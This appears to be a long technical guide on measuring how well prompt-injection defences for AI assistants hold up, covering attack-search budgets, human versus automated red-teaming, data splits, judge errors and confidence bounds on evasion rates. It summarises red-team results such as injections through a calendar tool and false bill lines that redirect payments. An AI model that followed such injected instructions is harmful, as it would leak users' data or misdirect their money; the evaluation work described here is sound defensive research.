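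A flat success curve may only show the limit of one attack method. On IPI Arena, a public set of 41 attack scenarios, PIMiner won 16 and made no progress after its 44th attempt. AutoPI won two scenarios that neither PIMiner nor Climbing the Hill could win. The gap between methods can be much larger. When Shi and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.5 through its calendar tool, random search never succeeded, so a tester who used it alone would have reported a perfect defence. A pair of language models that proposed and criticised attacks reached a 59.6% success rate, and tree search reached 94.6%.

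Repeated runs help for the same reason, since a search can start badly and never recover. The overlap between two runs also gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. If they win a and b cases, and m of those are the same, an estimate of the number of winnable cases is

a × b / m

Ecologists use this formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If two runs each succeed on 20 cases, and 10 of those cases are the same, the estimated total is 40, although the runs together found only 30.

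The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that all winnable cases are equally easy, and similar searches break both assumptions. The two versions of AutoPI in the table won 42.9% and 68.2% of cases, and 70.6% together, so their wins overlapped on about 40.5% of cases. From these figures, the formula estimates that about 72% of cases are winnable, but Climbing the Hill won 84.1%. Both versions of AutoPI started from the same template and used the same writing model, so they tended to miss the same cases.

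Agreement between methods is more convincing when they use different writing models. Damianakis and Psounis also attacked Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more resistant model. No program succeeded in more than six of the 97 cases, and the static template succeeded in four. That may well be because the model is robust, but all four programs used writing models from the Qwen family, and a stronger writing model might have succeeded more often.

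Writing models can also refuse to write attacks. On IPI Arena, AutoPI's writing model declined some of the attackers' goals, and 24% of its attempts to work through the list produced nothing usable. Scenarios where it never succeeded received an average of 378 attacks, out of a budget of 529. The tester should count the attacks that reached the pipeline, or the writing model's refusals will make the defence look stronger than it is.

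A search run against the defended model should do at least as well as any old attack built on the undefended one. Shi and colleagues ran three attack methods against eight defences, and in eight of the 24 combinations the old attacks did better. They suspect that the defences left the weaknesses in place but made the feedback too noisy for the search to follow, much as spoiled gradients hid weaknesses in image classifiers. A tester who sees this should count the old attack's successes and then repair the search, perhaps by giving it a different feedback signal.

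### People against programs

Even a search that passes these checks may miss attacks that people would find. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and compared their results with those of an automated search on selected scenarios and defences. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time with only limited information and feedback.

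"Collectively" means that a scenario counts as broken if any participant broke it. If each of 500 people had a 1% chance of breaking a scenario, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. A typical participant may therefore have been no better than the program. But every scenario the program failed on was breakable, so the automated test would have missed almost a third of the successful attacks on that subset.

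The comparison dates from 2025, and attackers such as Climbing the Hill are newer, so the gap may have narrowed. Nasr and colleagues point out that algorithms that need little compute have already broken image defences far more effectively than any human could, whereas attacks on language models have so far been more like ordinary computer security, where most new attacks come from human ingenuity.

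Human testers are expensive, however, and their work is hard to repeat. Shi and colleagues found their first successful injections against Gemini by hand, but couldn't keep up as the model changed and its responses varied from run to run. A sensible approach is to run the program on every case, then give human testers the cases where it found no successful attack, along with details of the defences. Any attack they find can go into the search's starting list for the next version.

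### How large the budget should be

Nasr and colleagues, who gave their attacker ample computing power, argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it fails after a cluster of GPUs has run for 24 hours. They accept that security can rest on how much computation an attack needs, as it does in cryptography, but breaking cryptography would take more computation than any existing technology can provide.

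Ma and colleagues think a benchmark should model an attacker who can post content online and rent time on a good language model. They take Nasr and colleagues' results to show which defences can be broken in principle, and offer their own small-budget test as a more practical measure. The test is also cheap enough for other researchers to repeat on every new defence.

A large search budget shows whether a determined attacker can find a way through, which an operator needs to know before claiming that a pipeline is robust. A small budget shows how much an attacker can achieve with little effort, which is more useful for judging how soon attacks are likely and how many people could carry them out. AutoDojo's six-round result can't support a claim of robustness, because its success rate was higher after twelve rounds.

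The amount of computing given to the search should depend partly on how much the attacker's goal is worth. Few people would use a week of computing to make an assistant send one silly message, but many would do so to redirect company payments. A successful text may also work on thousands of users, which makes a longer search worthwhile.

An operator can serve both purposes with one long search. The tester plots cases won against queries used, marks the number of queries that the account limits would allow a specified attacker, and continues the search until the curve levels off.

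## Scoring the attacks without bias

A long search tries hundreds or thousands of texts and keeps the ones that scored best. Some scored well because they are good attacks, and others by luck in the test cases, the model's random word choice or the program that marked the results. The tester can't tell which are which from the search record, and so needs fresh data to measure how well the kept texts work.

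### Search cases, selection cases and test cases

The tester should divide the cases into search, selection and test groups before the search begins. The attacker optimises its attacks on the search cases. The tester then compares the finished attacks on the selection cases, picks one, and measures it once on the test cases, which played no part in finding or choosing it.

The Gemini study by Shi and colleagues used most of this design. Each scenario combined one type of private data, one format for the injected text and one tool for the attacker to exploit, and had 2,000 prompts. The researchers set aside a validation set from these prompts, in addition to the 500 test prompts held out from the search. Each attack program produced fewer than 20 finished attacks.

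A small side experiment in the same study shows why the split matters. A program randomly changed the spelling and capital letters of a crude injection, and kept whichever version did best on 1,000 training prompts. After 100 steps, the success rate had risen from 8% to 44% on those prompts and from 4% to 32% on 500 validation prompts. A tester who reported the training result would have overstated the attack's success rate by 12 percentage points. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the original text already did 4 points worse on the validation prompts.

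A split tests only whether an attack generalises across whatever differs between the groups. Within each of Shi and colleagues' scenarios, the user's request and the system instructions stayed the same, and only the conversation and the private data changed. Their test results therefore show that an attack works in new conversations, but not that it works when the user asks for something else.

Near-copies can also end up on both sides of a split. Russinovich found in review that 12 of the 52 test samples in one of his collections used attack wordings that differed from a development wording only in letter case or a single space. He reported the overlap and kept the samples, because dropping them after seeing the results would have changed the test he had specified. A tester can avoid this problem by putting all cases built from the same template on the same side of the split.

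If the attacker may write a new text for each case, there is no finished text to carry over to the test cases, so the tester carries over the search program and its settings instead. The tester develops these on the search cases, compares alternatives on the selection cases, freezes the best one and runs it on the test cases. The program may query the live pipeline during this last step, as a real attacker would, but the tester may not adjust the program after seeing the test results.

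### The best of many attacks looks better than it is

Shi and colleagues departed from the three-way split in one respect, by measuring all the finished attacks on the test set and reporting the best result. They reasoned that an attacker would submit only their best text. But an attacker would have to choose that text based on their own trials, without seeing the results on the victims.

Suppose twenty attacks all have a true success rate of 30%. Measured on 50 cases each, their observed rates will scatter around 30% with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, and the highest of the twenty will usually be well above the true rate. For k equally good attacks measured independently on n cases, the expected best result is approximately

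p + m × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true rate and m is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For twenty attacks, m is about 1.87.

| Attacks compared | Expected best result on 50 cases | Expected best result on 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 32% |
| 20 | 42% | 34% |
| 100 | 46% | 35% |

The bias is smaller if the attacks tend to succeed on the same cases, because their measured rates are then correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between the twenty rates, the expected best result on 50 cases is about 39% instead of 42%. The bias also shrinks if one attack is clearly better than the rest.

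With 500 test cases and fewer than 20 attacks, the error in Shi and colleagues' figures can hardly have averaged more than about 4 points. It must have been smaller still for their most successful attacks, because those worked on nearly every test case and chance could add little to their scores. An error of this size doesn't affect their conclusions. With only 50 cases the error could be large enough to matter, but a tester can remove the bias altogether by choosing the attack on separate selection cases.

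This error makes the defence look weaker than it is by overstating the attack's strength, while a weak search makes the defence look stronger than it is. A tester shouldn't rely on the two errors cancelling out, since the size of the error from a weak search is usually unknown.

Counting a case as lost if any of the twenty attacks succeeds doesn't create this bias, as long as all twenty count towards the query budget. For models that choose between supplied options, *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of tasks on which at least one attack text works and the share of attack texts that work. The evasion rate corresponds to the first.

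### Submitting each attack again

A single success doesn't show how often an attack works, so the tester should reset the replica and submit each winning text again, perhaps ten times. If the pipeline keeps a query history, the tester has to clear it between submissions, or the repeats will mostly measure how well the pipeline detects duplicates.

Suppose the search finds a successful attack in 60 of 200 test cases. The tester resubmits each winning text ten times. Of the 60 texts, 24 work at least nine times, 21 work between one and eight times, and 15 never work again. The tester should report that the attacker succeeded at least once in 30% of cases and reliably in 12%. The 15 texts that never worked again still count towards the 30% if the forbidden email really left the outbox.

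The original success must not count as one of the ten tries. The search kept the text because it worked, so that try was certain to be a success. If an attack works once in ten new submissions, the best estimate of its success rate is one in ten, not two in eleven.

"Reliably" also needs a definition before the test, because the label depends on the number of repeats. An attack that works 80% of the time has a 38% chance of succeeding at least nine times in ten, and an 11% chance of succeeding all ten times. Publishing the average success rate on resubmission also helps, because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

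The first figure matters more to the operator if the attacker needs only one redirected payment and can keep sending emails. Reliability matters more if the attacker has one chance with each victim or wants to use the same text on thousands of users.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

All of these figures rely on a *judge*, the program, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded. For the email assistant, the best judge is usually a program that checks the replica's outbox for a message sending the forecast to the wrong address. Shi and colleagues used a strict check of this type, counting an attack as successful only if the model made a working tool call that contained the private data. Writing out the text of the call didn't count.

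The measured success rate can depend heavily on how strictly the scoring program defines success. Russinovich's search for ways to slip an attacker's value into a legitimate tool call succeeded on 13 of 18 samples when any manipulation of the targeted field counted, but on only one when the attacker's exact text had to arrive. Without the defence, the same two definitions gave 18 and three. The operator should choose the definition according to the harm an attack would cause. Exact text matters for a payment, because an account number with one wrong digit probably earns the attacker nothing, whereas a profit forecast is leaked even if it is paraphrased.

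Programs that check the outcome make mistakes too. In Russinovich's replay of old contest emails on Qwen3-30B, the checker at first missed 13 of the 117 successful attacks because the model had written its tool calls in another format. In the replay on gpt-oss-20b with CounterSteer on, the checker flagged one success, but the model had only quoted the attacker's text while refusing to obey it. He found these errors by auditing the results. When successes are few, a person can read them all, plus a random sample of the failures.

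Checking the outbox can't show whether some attacks succeeded, such as getting the assistant to write a misleading summary, so the tester needs people or a language model to judge the text. Russinovich tried a language model as a judge of ordinary usefulness and rejected it. The model marked 12 of 24 outputs as correct when an exact comparison found one correct, and it sometimes gave different verdicts on identical outputs.

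Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how much such inconsistency affects jailbreak results. They ran four attack programs on five models and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier built on a language model, as the judge. Success rates were 12 to 24 points lower when an attack counted only if the judge classified its output as harmful all ten times, rather than on a single verdict. The difference disappeared when they turned off the judge's random sampling, so it came from inconsistent verdicts and not from variation in the target model. Judging one stored output ten times doesn't measure variation in the target's responses, which requires submitting the attack repeatedly.

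Requiring ten harmful verdicts introduces its own bias. If a judge recognises a real success 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will recognise that success ten times in a row only 35% of the time. A majority vote avoids this. Turning off random sampling makes the verdicts repeatable, but the judge can still make the same mistake every time. In the most extreme comparison by Monteuuis and colleagues, one attack's success rate was 86% with sampling off and 32% with sampling fully on and ten harmful verdicts required. The difference alone doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

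An attack can also appear to succeed because it changed the right answer. Lan and colleagues edited the inputs to decision tasks in ways meant to leave the right answer unchanged, and at first counted every wrong answer as a success. They then had two other language models answer each edited task, and kept only the successes where both still gave the original answer. The success rate on Jev, the model they had used to build the attacks, fell from 69.7% to 36.6%. On one set of tasks about choosing a relevant passage, it fell from 98.0% to 20.4%.

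Many of the apparent failures may therefore have been reasonable answers to altered questions. But the check can also discard real successes, because an edit that misleads the target may mislead the two checking models too. Jailbreak tests have a similar problem when the attacker's model rewrites a forbidden request until it is harmless and the target then answers it.

### False positives and a low evasion rate

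A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its *specificity* is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 20 of 1,000 cases, a true rate of 2%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The judge will flag 18 of the 20 successes, but it will also wrongly flag about 29 of the 980 failures. The tester will see about 47 successes, an observed rate of 4.7%, and most of them will be false.

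*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relationship:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving it for the true rate gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language-model judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

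In the example, this is (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ 0.87, or 2%. The formula requires a calibration set of outputs that people have labelled, separate from the test results. It also requires a judge that does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the judge is only slightly better, the denominator is close to zero and the correction becomes unstable, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes. With a sensitivity and specificity of 60% each, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of five percentage points in the estimate.

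Even with a good judge, a low evasion rate is hard to estimate accurately. If the tester believed the specificity was 96% instead of 97%, the corrected rate in the example would be 0.9%. At 98%, it would be 3.1%. Calibration sets are often too small to settle a one-point difference. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calibrated GPT-5.4 as a judge of whether two reviewers' points about a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. One more mistake among those 94 would have lowered the measured specificity by about a point.

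The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the test results as on the calibration set. This assumption fails if the search used the judge's verdict as its feedback signal, because the search then favours outputs that the judge marks as successes, whether or not they are. Suppose the pipeline never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 3% of outputs, independently of one another. If the search makes up to 50 tries at each case and stops at the first flagged success, it will report success on about 78% of the cases. The formula would then raise this to 86%, although the true evasion rate is zero.

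Monteuuis and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. For one attack that samples many variants, making the search judge noisier shifted the final success rate by up to 30 points, and the noise compounded when the same model also did the final scoring. Using a different judge for the final scoring helps, but two language models may share some errors, so the tester needs people to label outputs from the finished search, not just ordinary outputs.

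When the evasion rate is low, it is often simpler for people to read every success the judge reports. In the example of 1,000 cases, they would read 47 transcripts and find the 18 real successes. The judge would still have missed two among the other 953. A random sample of 200 of those would usually contain neither, so the tester also needs a confidence bound on how many the sample could have missed.

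### Which cases belong in the denominator

The tester should fix the list of cases before the attack and use the same list for every version of the pipeline. If the filter blocks an attack or the model refuses, the case stays on the list and counts as a failure for the attacker. The tester can leave out cases where the attacker's goal is impossible, such as using a tool that the assistant doesn't have, but should decide this without looking at the attack results.

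A common rule for classifiers is to count only the inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack, as Lan and colleagues do. For an assistant, this rule can make a defence look better or worse just because the defence changes which ordinary tasks the assistant completes. Suppose an assistant completes 160 of 200 tasks without a filter and 80 with it, and the attacker wins 16 of the completed tasks in each condition. The measured evasion rate would double from 10% to 20%, although the attacker won the same number of tasks.

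Some exclusions are reasonable but change what the success rate means. Shi and colleagues assumed that the assistant always retrieved the attacker's text. If a real assistant retrieved it only half the time, the end-to-end rate would be roughly half of theirs. In Russinovich's main AgentDojo run on gpt-oss-20b, 7.9% of attacks succeeded with CounterSteer on, all of them in tasks where users had told the assistant to follow instructions in the retrieved material. He considers such attacks outside the defence's scope, and without those tasks the count was 0 out of 141. He sorted the tasks by the user's request alone, but decided to separate them after seeing results. The 7.9% rate is still the relevant one for an operator whose users give such instructions.

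How a timeout is scored should depend on its cause. If the connection fails before the pipeline can respond, the tester should run the case again. If the deployed pipeline has a time limit and the attack exceeds it, the attacker has failed. But if only the test software cut the run short, the outcome is unknown. Suppose the attacker wins 10 of 200 cases and the test software cuts off another 40. The evasion rate is 5% if all 40 would have failed and 25% if all would have succeeded. Dropping them gives 6.25%, which hides the uncertainty.

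The tester can publish the lowest and highest possible success rates, then read the transcripts to narrow the range. In one of Russinovich's tests, none of the 52 attacks was counted as successful, but four outputs had apparently reached the length limit, so the success rate could have been as high as 7.7%. On inspection, three of the four outputs were complete, which left one unknown outcome.

Choosing cases because they are vulnerable changes what the success rate measures more than any of these rules does. Both He and colleagues' 40 cases and Lan and colleagues' final collection were chosen this way. Lan and colleagues kept 141 of 10,093 edited texts, favouring those that fooled more of the six models they used for selection. A collection like this is useful for comparing models on a small number of cases, but the success rate on it can't be read as the share of ordinary cases in which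 an attacker would succeed.

A tester who wants to concentrate on vulnerable cases can still estimate the overall success rate by also testing a random sample of the others. Suppose an old attack succeeded on 100 of 1,000 cases before the operator added any defence. The new search succeeds on 40% of those 100 and on 5% of a random sample from the other 900. Weighting each rate by its share of the cases gives an overall rate of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5%, or 8.5%, compared with 40% if the tester reported only the vulnerable cases.

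## Putting confidence bounds on the evasion rate

If an attacker wins none of 50 cases, the evasion rate could still be well above zero. At a true rate of 5%, the attacker would lose all 50 cases about 8% of the time. An operator who wants to claim that a pipeline is safe therefore needs an upper confidence bound, a limit computed from the sample that lies above the true rate in, say, 95% of repeated tests.

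### The exact bound

Suppose the true evasion rate is p and the n cases are independent. The probability that the attacker wins exactly k of them is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. Adding these probabilities for k = 0 up to x gives the chance of x or fewer wins, which shrinks as p grows. After observing x wins, the tester looks for the rate p_U at which so few wins would happen only 5% of the time:

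Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) × p_U^k × (1 − p_U)^(n − k) = 0.05

This p_U is the 95% upper bound. Whatever the true rate, the probability that the bound falls below it is less than 5%, because this happens only when the number of wins is unusually low. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the method in 1934. Most statistical software can compute the bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. The matching lower bound is the 5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, or zero if the attacker never won.

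With no wins, only one term of the sum remains:

(1 − p_U)^n = 0.05, so p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n. The table shows how many cases a tester needs to bring the upper bound down to a given level.

| Cases the attacker won | Cases needed for a bound of 10% | For 5% | For 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |
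| 10 | 167 | 336 | 1,693 |

The smallest sample in each column is usually a poor choice, because the pipeline passes only if the attacker never succeeds. If a pipeline's true evasion rate is 1%, the attacker will succeed in at least one of 59 cases about 45% of the time, and the tester will then fail to show that the rate is below 5%. With 208 cases and up to five successes allowed, the same pipeline would pass about 98% of the time.

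Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *GuidedBench*, a jailbreak benchmark of 200 questions, and judged that adding more would narrow the confidence intervals only slightly. That is reasonable for comparing attacks that succeed fairly often, since halving the width of an interval takes four times as many cases. But 200 cases can't show that an evasion rate is below 1%, even if every attack fails.

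### Faster formulas and where they fail

The Wilson interval is a good approximation that needs no special software. If p̂ is the observed rate, its limits are

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound and 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. A two-sided interval leaves 2.5% for errors on each side, so its upper end is higher than the one-sided bound.

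The more familiar normal approximation is p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). If the attacker wins 14 of 200 cases, the one-sided upper bound is 10.7% by the exact method, 10.6% by Wilson's and 10.0% by the normal approximation, so the choice hardly matters. It matters a great deal when successes are rare, because the normal formula gives an upper bound of zero if there are none. If the true evasion rate is 1%, a test of 100 cases will find no successes 37% of the time, and the normal formula would then make it look certain that the pipeline can't be beaten.

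Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of benchmarks with known true rates. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so it hides much worse coverage near zero, where the rates in robustness tests usually fall.

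Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results many times, have the same fault, because a resample of 100 failures is always 100 failures. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated samples of 15 to 100 and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals.

Both papers recommend Wilson's formula for a single success rate. Bowyer and colleagues prefer it to the exact method because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. For a safety claim, though, the exact bound is a better choice. With no successes in 59 cases, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 4.4% with Wilson's formula and 5.0% with the exact method. If the true rate were just above 4.4%, a tester would see no successes about 7% of the time, so the Wilson bound would be too low more often than the nominal 5%.

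In Russinovich's test of CounterSteer on Gemma-4-31B, an open-weights model, attacks that slip a value into a legitimate tool call succeeded on 2 of 52 samples. That rate, 3.8%, meets his bar of 5%, but he notes that the upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval, 13.0%, does not. With two successes, he would have needed 124 independent samples to bring even a one-sided upper bound down to 5%.

### What counts as one observation

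All these formulas assume that the cases are independent draws from the population the operator cares about. If the tester writes 59 cases by hand, the bound applies at best to other cases that the same person might have written. Russinovich's main AgentDojo runs used a fixed subset of 180 of the benchmark's 629 pairs of user task and attacker goal, chosen from all four suites. Results on the subset can support a claim about the other 449 pairs, but they are much weaker evidence about what a company's own users will ask for. An operator can get closer to that population by sampling user tasks at random from real requests and removing private details.

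Repeated runs can make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose a tester runs finished attacks ten times on each of 50 cases. That makes 500 results, but if an attack fails once on a case, it will probably fail there again. With m runs per case and a correlation of ρ between runs on the same case, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative about the average success rate per run is

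effective sample size = (cases × m) ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 500 runs are equivalent to about 91 independent trials (500/5.5). If every run failed, the upper bound would be 0.6% for 500 independent trials, 3.2% for 91 and 5.8% for 50. The tester can't estimate the correlation when every run fails, so the safe choice is to count only the 50 cases. This also matches the evasion rate, which counts each case once.

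Results from different cases can also be correlated. In Ma and colleagues' study, the 24 cases in which the user left the action open came from only four user tasks. If each task supplied six cases and the correlation within each task was 0.5, the 24 cases would provide about as much information as seven independent ones.

The usual correction, the clustered standard error, adds a term for every pair of results in the same group. Bowyer and colleagues found that it still gave intervals with the wrong coverage in small samples, and it is zero when there are no successes. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model had the right coverage at every sample size. This model gives each group its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate, and is used to estimate the range of plausible overall rates from the data.

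The tester also has to group the samples appropriately. For the Gemma result, Russinovich gives a second interval, grouped by the document that carried the attack, which lowers the upper bound from 13.0% to 9.6%. Allowing for related cases usually raises an upper bound, so it would be unwise to read this drop as extra precision, especially with two successes. Both successes used the same attack wording, which suggests that samples sharing a wording may be more closely related than samples sharing a document.

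The search itself can be the unit that matters. Suppose one search produces a single email, and the tester tries it on 200 cases. The result is a good measurement of that email, but another search might have found a much better one. If the tester runs five independent searches and none finds an email that works, the upper bound on the chance that the next search succeeds is

1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%

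Reducing that to 10% takes 29 failed searches. At the 132 runs per search in the earlier AutoDojo example, that comes to 3,828 runs of the assistant.

The problem is smaller when each case gets its own search, because luck then averages out across cases. But all the searches still use the same writing model and instructions. If that model is bad at a certain type of attack, adding cases won't reveal it.

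### Lower bounds cover stronger attackers

Let R(A) be the evasion rate for an attacker A, and let R* be the highest rate that any attacker with the same access and query budget could achieve on the same kind of cases. R* can't be lower than R(A). A lower confidence bound on R(A) is therefore also a lower confidence bound on R*, but an upper confidence bound on R(A) doesn't limit how high R* could be.

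If an attacker succeeds in 14 of 200 cases, the exact one-sided 95% bounds on its evasion rate are 4.3% and 10.7%. The operator can be 95% confident that the best attacker with the same access and budget would succeed at least 4.3% of the time. The 10.7% bound applies only to the attacker tested. A better search might succeed in half the cases, and testing the same attacker on more cases would not rule that out.

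Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, similarly argues that for systems that choose between fixed outputs, the measured attack success rate approaches the system's vulnerability to the tested family of attacks as the sample grows. Under the thesis's assumptions, one minus that rate approaches an upper bound on robustness, so the system's actual robustness may be lower.

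A fairly small test can be enough to reject a defence. Nasr and colleagues' search beat MetaSecAlign in 96% of 80 cases (presumably 77). If the cases are a fair sample, the lower bound on the evasion rate is about 91%, whether or not a stronger attacker exists. The successes must be real and come from fresh test cases. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds a lower bound into the attack itself, by testing random variants of an input and calculating a minimum success rate for further variants.

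CounterSteer shows that an upper bound on the evasion rate under one set of conditions can be far too low under others. None of the 2,052 replayed contest emails beat the defence on gpt-oss-20b, which gives an upper bound of 0.15% if the trials were independent. On the AutoDojo benchmark, an adaptive attacker succeeded 17.5% of the time against the same defended model, about 120 times the bound.

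Most of the gap comes from the change of test cases, not from adaptation. Russinovich reports that AutoDojo's static starting texts already succeeded 14.7% of the time, so the search added only 2.8 percentage points. The cases themselves differ: in AutoDojo's banking tasks, for example, users tell the assistant to pay whatever a document lists, and the winning attack is a false line on a bill, which has no equivalent in the contest emails.

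Even for the contest emails, the 0.15% figure makes the defence look stronger than the evidence supports, because only 128 of the trials had succeeded without it. No successes in those 128 gives an upper bound of 2.3%, and the true bound is probably higher because many of the emails shared a technique.

### Risk over many tries

An evasion rate measured with 100 tries per case doesn't directly give the rate for an attacker who makes 1,000. Some cases are much easier to break than others, whereas the formula for independent tries assumes that every try has the same chance of success. If θ is the chance that one try succeeds on a particular case, the share of cases still unbroken after N tries is the average of (1 − θ)^N over all cases. This share depends mostly on how many cases have a very small θ.

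Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of θ with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. The number of successes in a fixed number of tries then follows a *beta-binomial* distribution, and the expected share of unbroken cases is

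Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N) ÷ ( Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N) )

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N this is close to a constant times N^(−α). Ten times as many tries therefore multiply the share of unbroken cases by 10^(−α), so the evasion rate climbs slowly if α is small.

Suppose the average chance of success per try is 2%. If the chance is the same for every case, the attacker wins 87% of cases within 100 tries and practically all of them within 1,000. If it instead varies between cases according to a beta distribution with α = 0.3 and β = 14.7, the average is still 2%, but the attacker wins only about 46% of cases within 100 tries and 72% within 1,000, because the easy cases take few tries and the rest take many more.

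The researchers' method, SABER, counts the successes in n tries at each case and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. It then starts from the measured evasion rate at n tries and extends it:

rate at N tries = 1 − (1 − rate at n tries) × (n/N)^α

The test of SABER used 159 harmful requests from a public benchmark, three attack programs, two target models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for independent tries, had an average error of 12.04 points. It does badly because it treats any request with no successes in 100 tries as unbreakable.

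SABER's largest error was 6.05 points. It predicted that an attack that randomly alters letters and capitals would reach 82.5% against GPT-4.1-mini, and the attack reached 88.6%. A result for one try can also be misleading. Against the same model, this attack did worse than a trained attack program on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

The prediction relies on several assumptions that often fail for a search against a deployed pipeline:

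- Every try at a case has the same chance of success. A search that learns from its failures should do better on later tries, while an account ban could stop it altogether.
- No case is completely unbreakable. If a tool permission blocks the attacker's goal in 30% of cases, the evasion rate can never exceed 70%. Feng, Liu and colleagues offer a version of the model with a fixed share of unbreakable cases, but 100 failures look the same whether the chance of success is zero or one in a million.
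- The judge doesn't produce false successes, which would add up over 1,000 tries.
- The pipeline, attacker and cases stay the same. A fit for one attack program says nothing about another.

The confidence interval the researchers propose for this prediction allows for uncertainty in α but treats the measured rate at n tries as exact. With 159 requests and a measured rate of 80%, that rate alone has a margin of error of about six points when applied to new requests. The average error of 1.66 points doesn't include this uncertainty, because they made and checked those predictions on the same requests. When they fitted the model to only 40 of the requests, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

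If the attacker never succeeds, the tester can't estimate α but can still bound the evasion rate for a larger number of tries, without assuming a particular distribution of θ. A thousand tries can be split into ten blocks of 100, and the chance of success in at least one block is no more than the sum of the chances in each. Ten times as many tries can therefore raise the evasion rate at most tenfold, provided the attacker doesn't improve from one block to the next. If the attacker succeeds in none of 200 cases with 100 tries each, the upper bound on the evasion rate is 1.5% at 100 tries and 15% at 1,000.

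### Comparing two defences

An operator who wants to know whether a new filter is better than the old one should test both on the same cases. Only the cases where the attacker beats one filter but not the other help to decide which is better.

Suppose the attacker gets past the old filter in 30 of 200 cases and past the new one in 18 of the same 200. If the tester ignores the pairing and just compares 15% with 9%, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time between equally good filters. Now suppose the records show that the attacker got past both filters in 13 cases, only the old one in 17 and only the new one in 5. If the filters were equally good, each of the 22 cases where the results differ would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 would have a probability of 1.7%.

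This is McNemar's test. Arawjo recommends the less conservative mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed and gives 1.1% here.

The operator also needs to know how large the improvement is. For that, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval. Let a be the number of cases that the attacker won only with the old filter, and b the number won only with the new one. The interval is

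d ± 1.96 × √( ( (a + b + 2)/(n + 2) − d² ) ÷ (n + 2) ), where d = (a − b)/(n + 2)

In the example, the new filter lowers the evasion rate by between 1.3 and 10.6 percentage points. The filter is probably better, but the improvement could be trivial. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired results instead. In Arawjo's simulations, Bonett–Price intervals were more reliable than the Bayesian ones in the worst conditions and much faster to compute.

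Both filters need a fresh search with the same budget. Some of the 22 cases where the results differ may be due to luck in the search, since two searches against the same filter would also succeed on slightly different cases. Running the search twice against the old filter shows how many differences to expect from luck alone.

If a language model decides which attacks succeeded, its errors can produce an apparent difference where none exists. Arawjo found that high agreement with human judges doesn't prevent this. For scores on a five-point scale, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. His software estimates the model's bias from people's labels on a random sample of outputs, then corrects the difference and widens the confidence interval accordingly.

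### Repeated looks and several attack methods

The 5% error rate of a confidence bound applies when the sample size is chosen in advance. Suppose an operator wants an upper bound on the evasion rate below 5% and checks after 59 cases. If the attacker has succeeded in one, the tester continues to 93 cases, then to 124 and 153, stopping as soon as the number of successes is low enough to meet the limit in the table above. Each check alone has an error rate of about 5%, but a pipeline with a true evasion rate of exactly 5% would pass at one of the four checks 10.6% of the time.

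The simplest solution is to choose the number of cases beforehand and calculate the bound once. An operator who wants four chances to stop can divide the allowed error equally among them and use a 98.75% bound at each check. With no successes, the first possible stopping point is 86 cases instead of 59. Statisticians have also developed *confidence sequences*, which stay valid however often the operator checks the results but give a wider bound.

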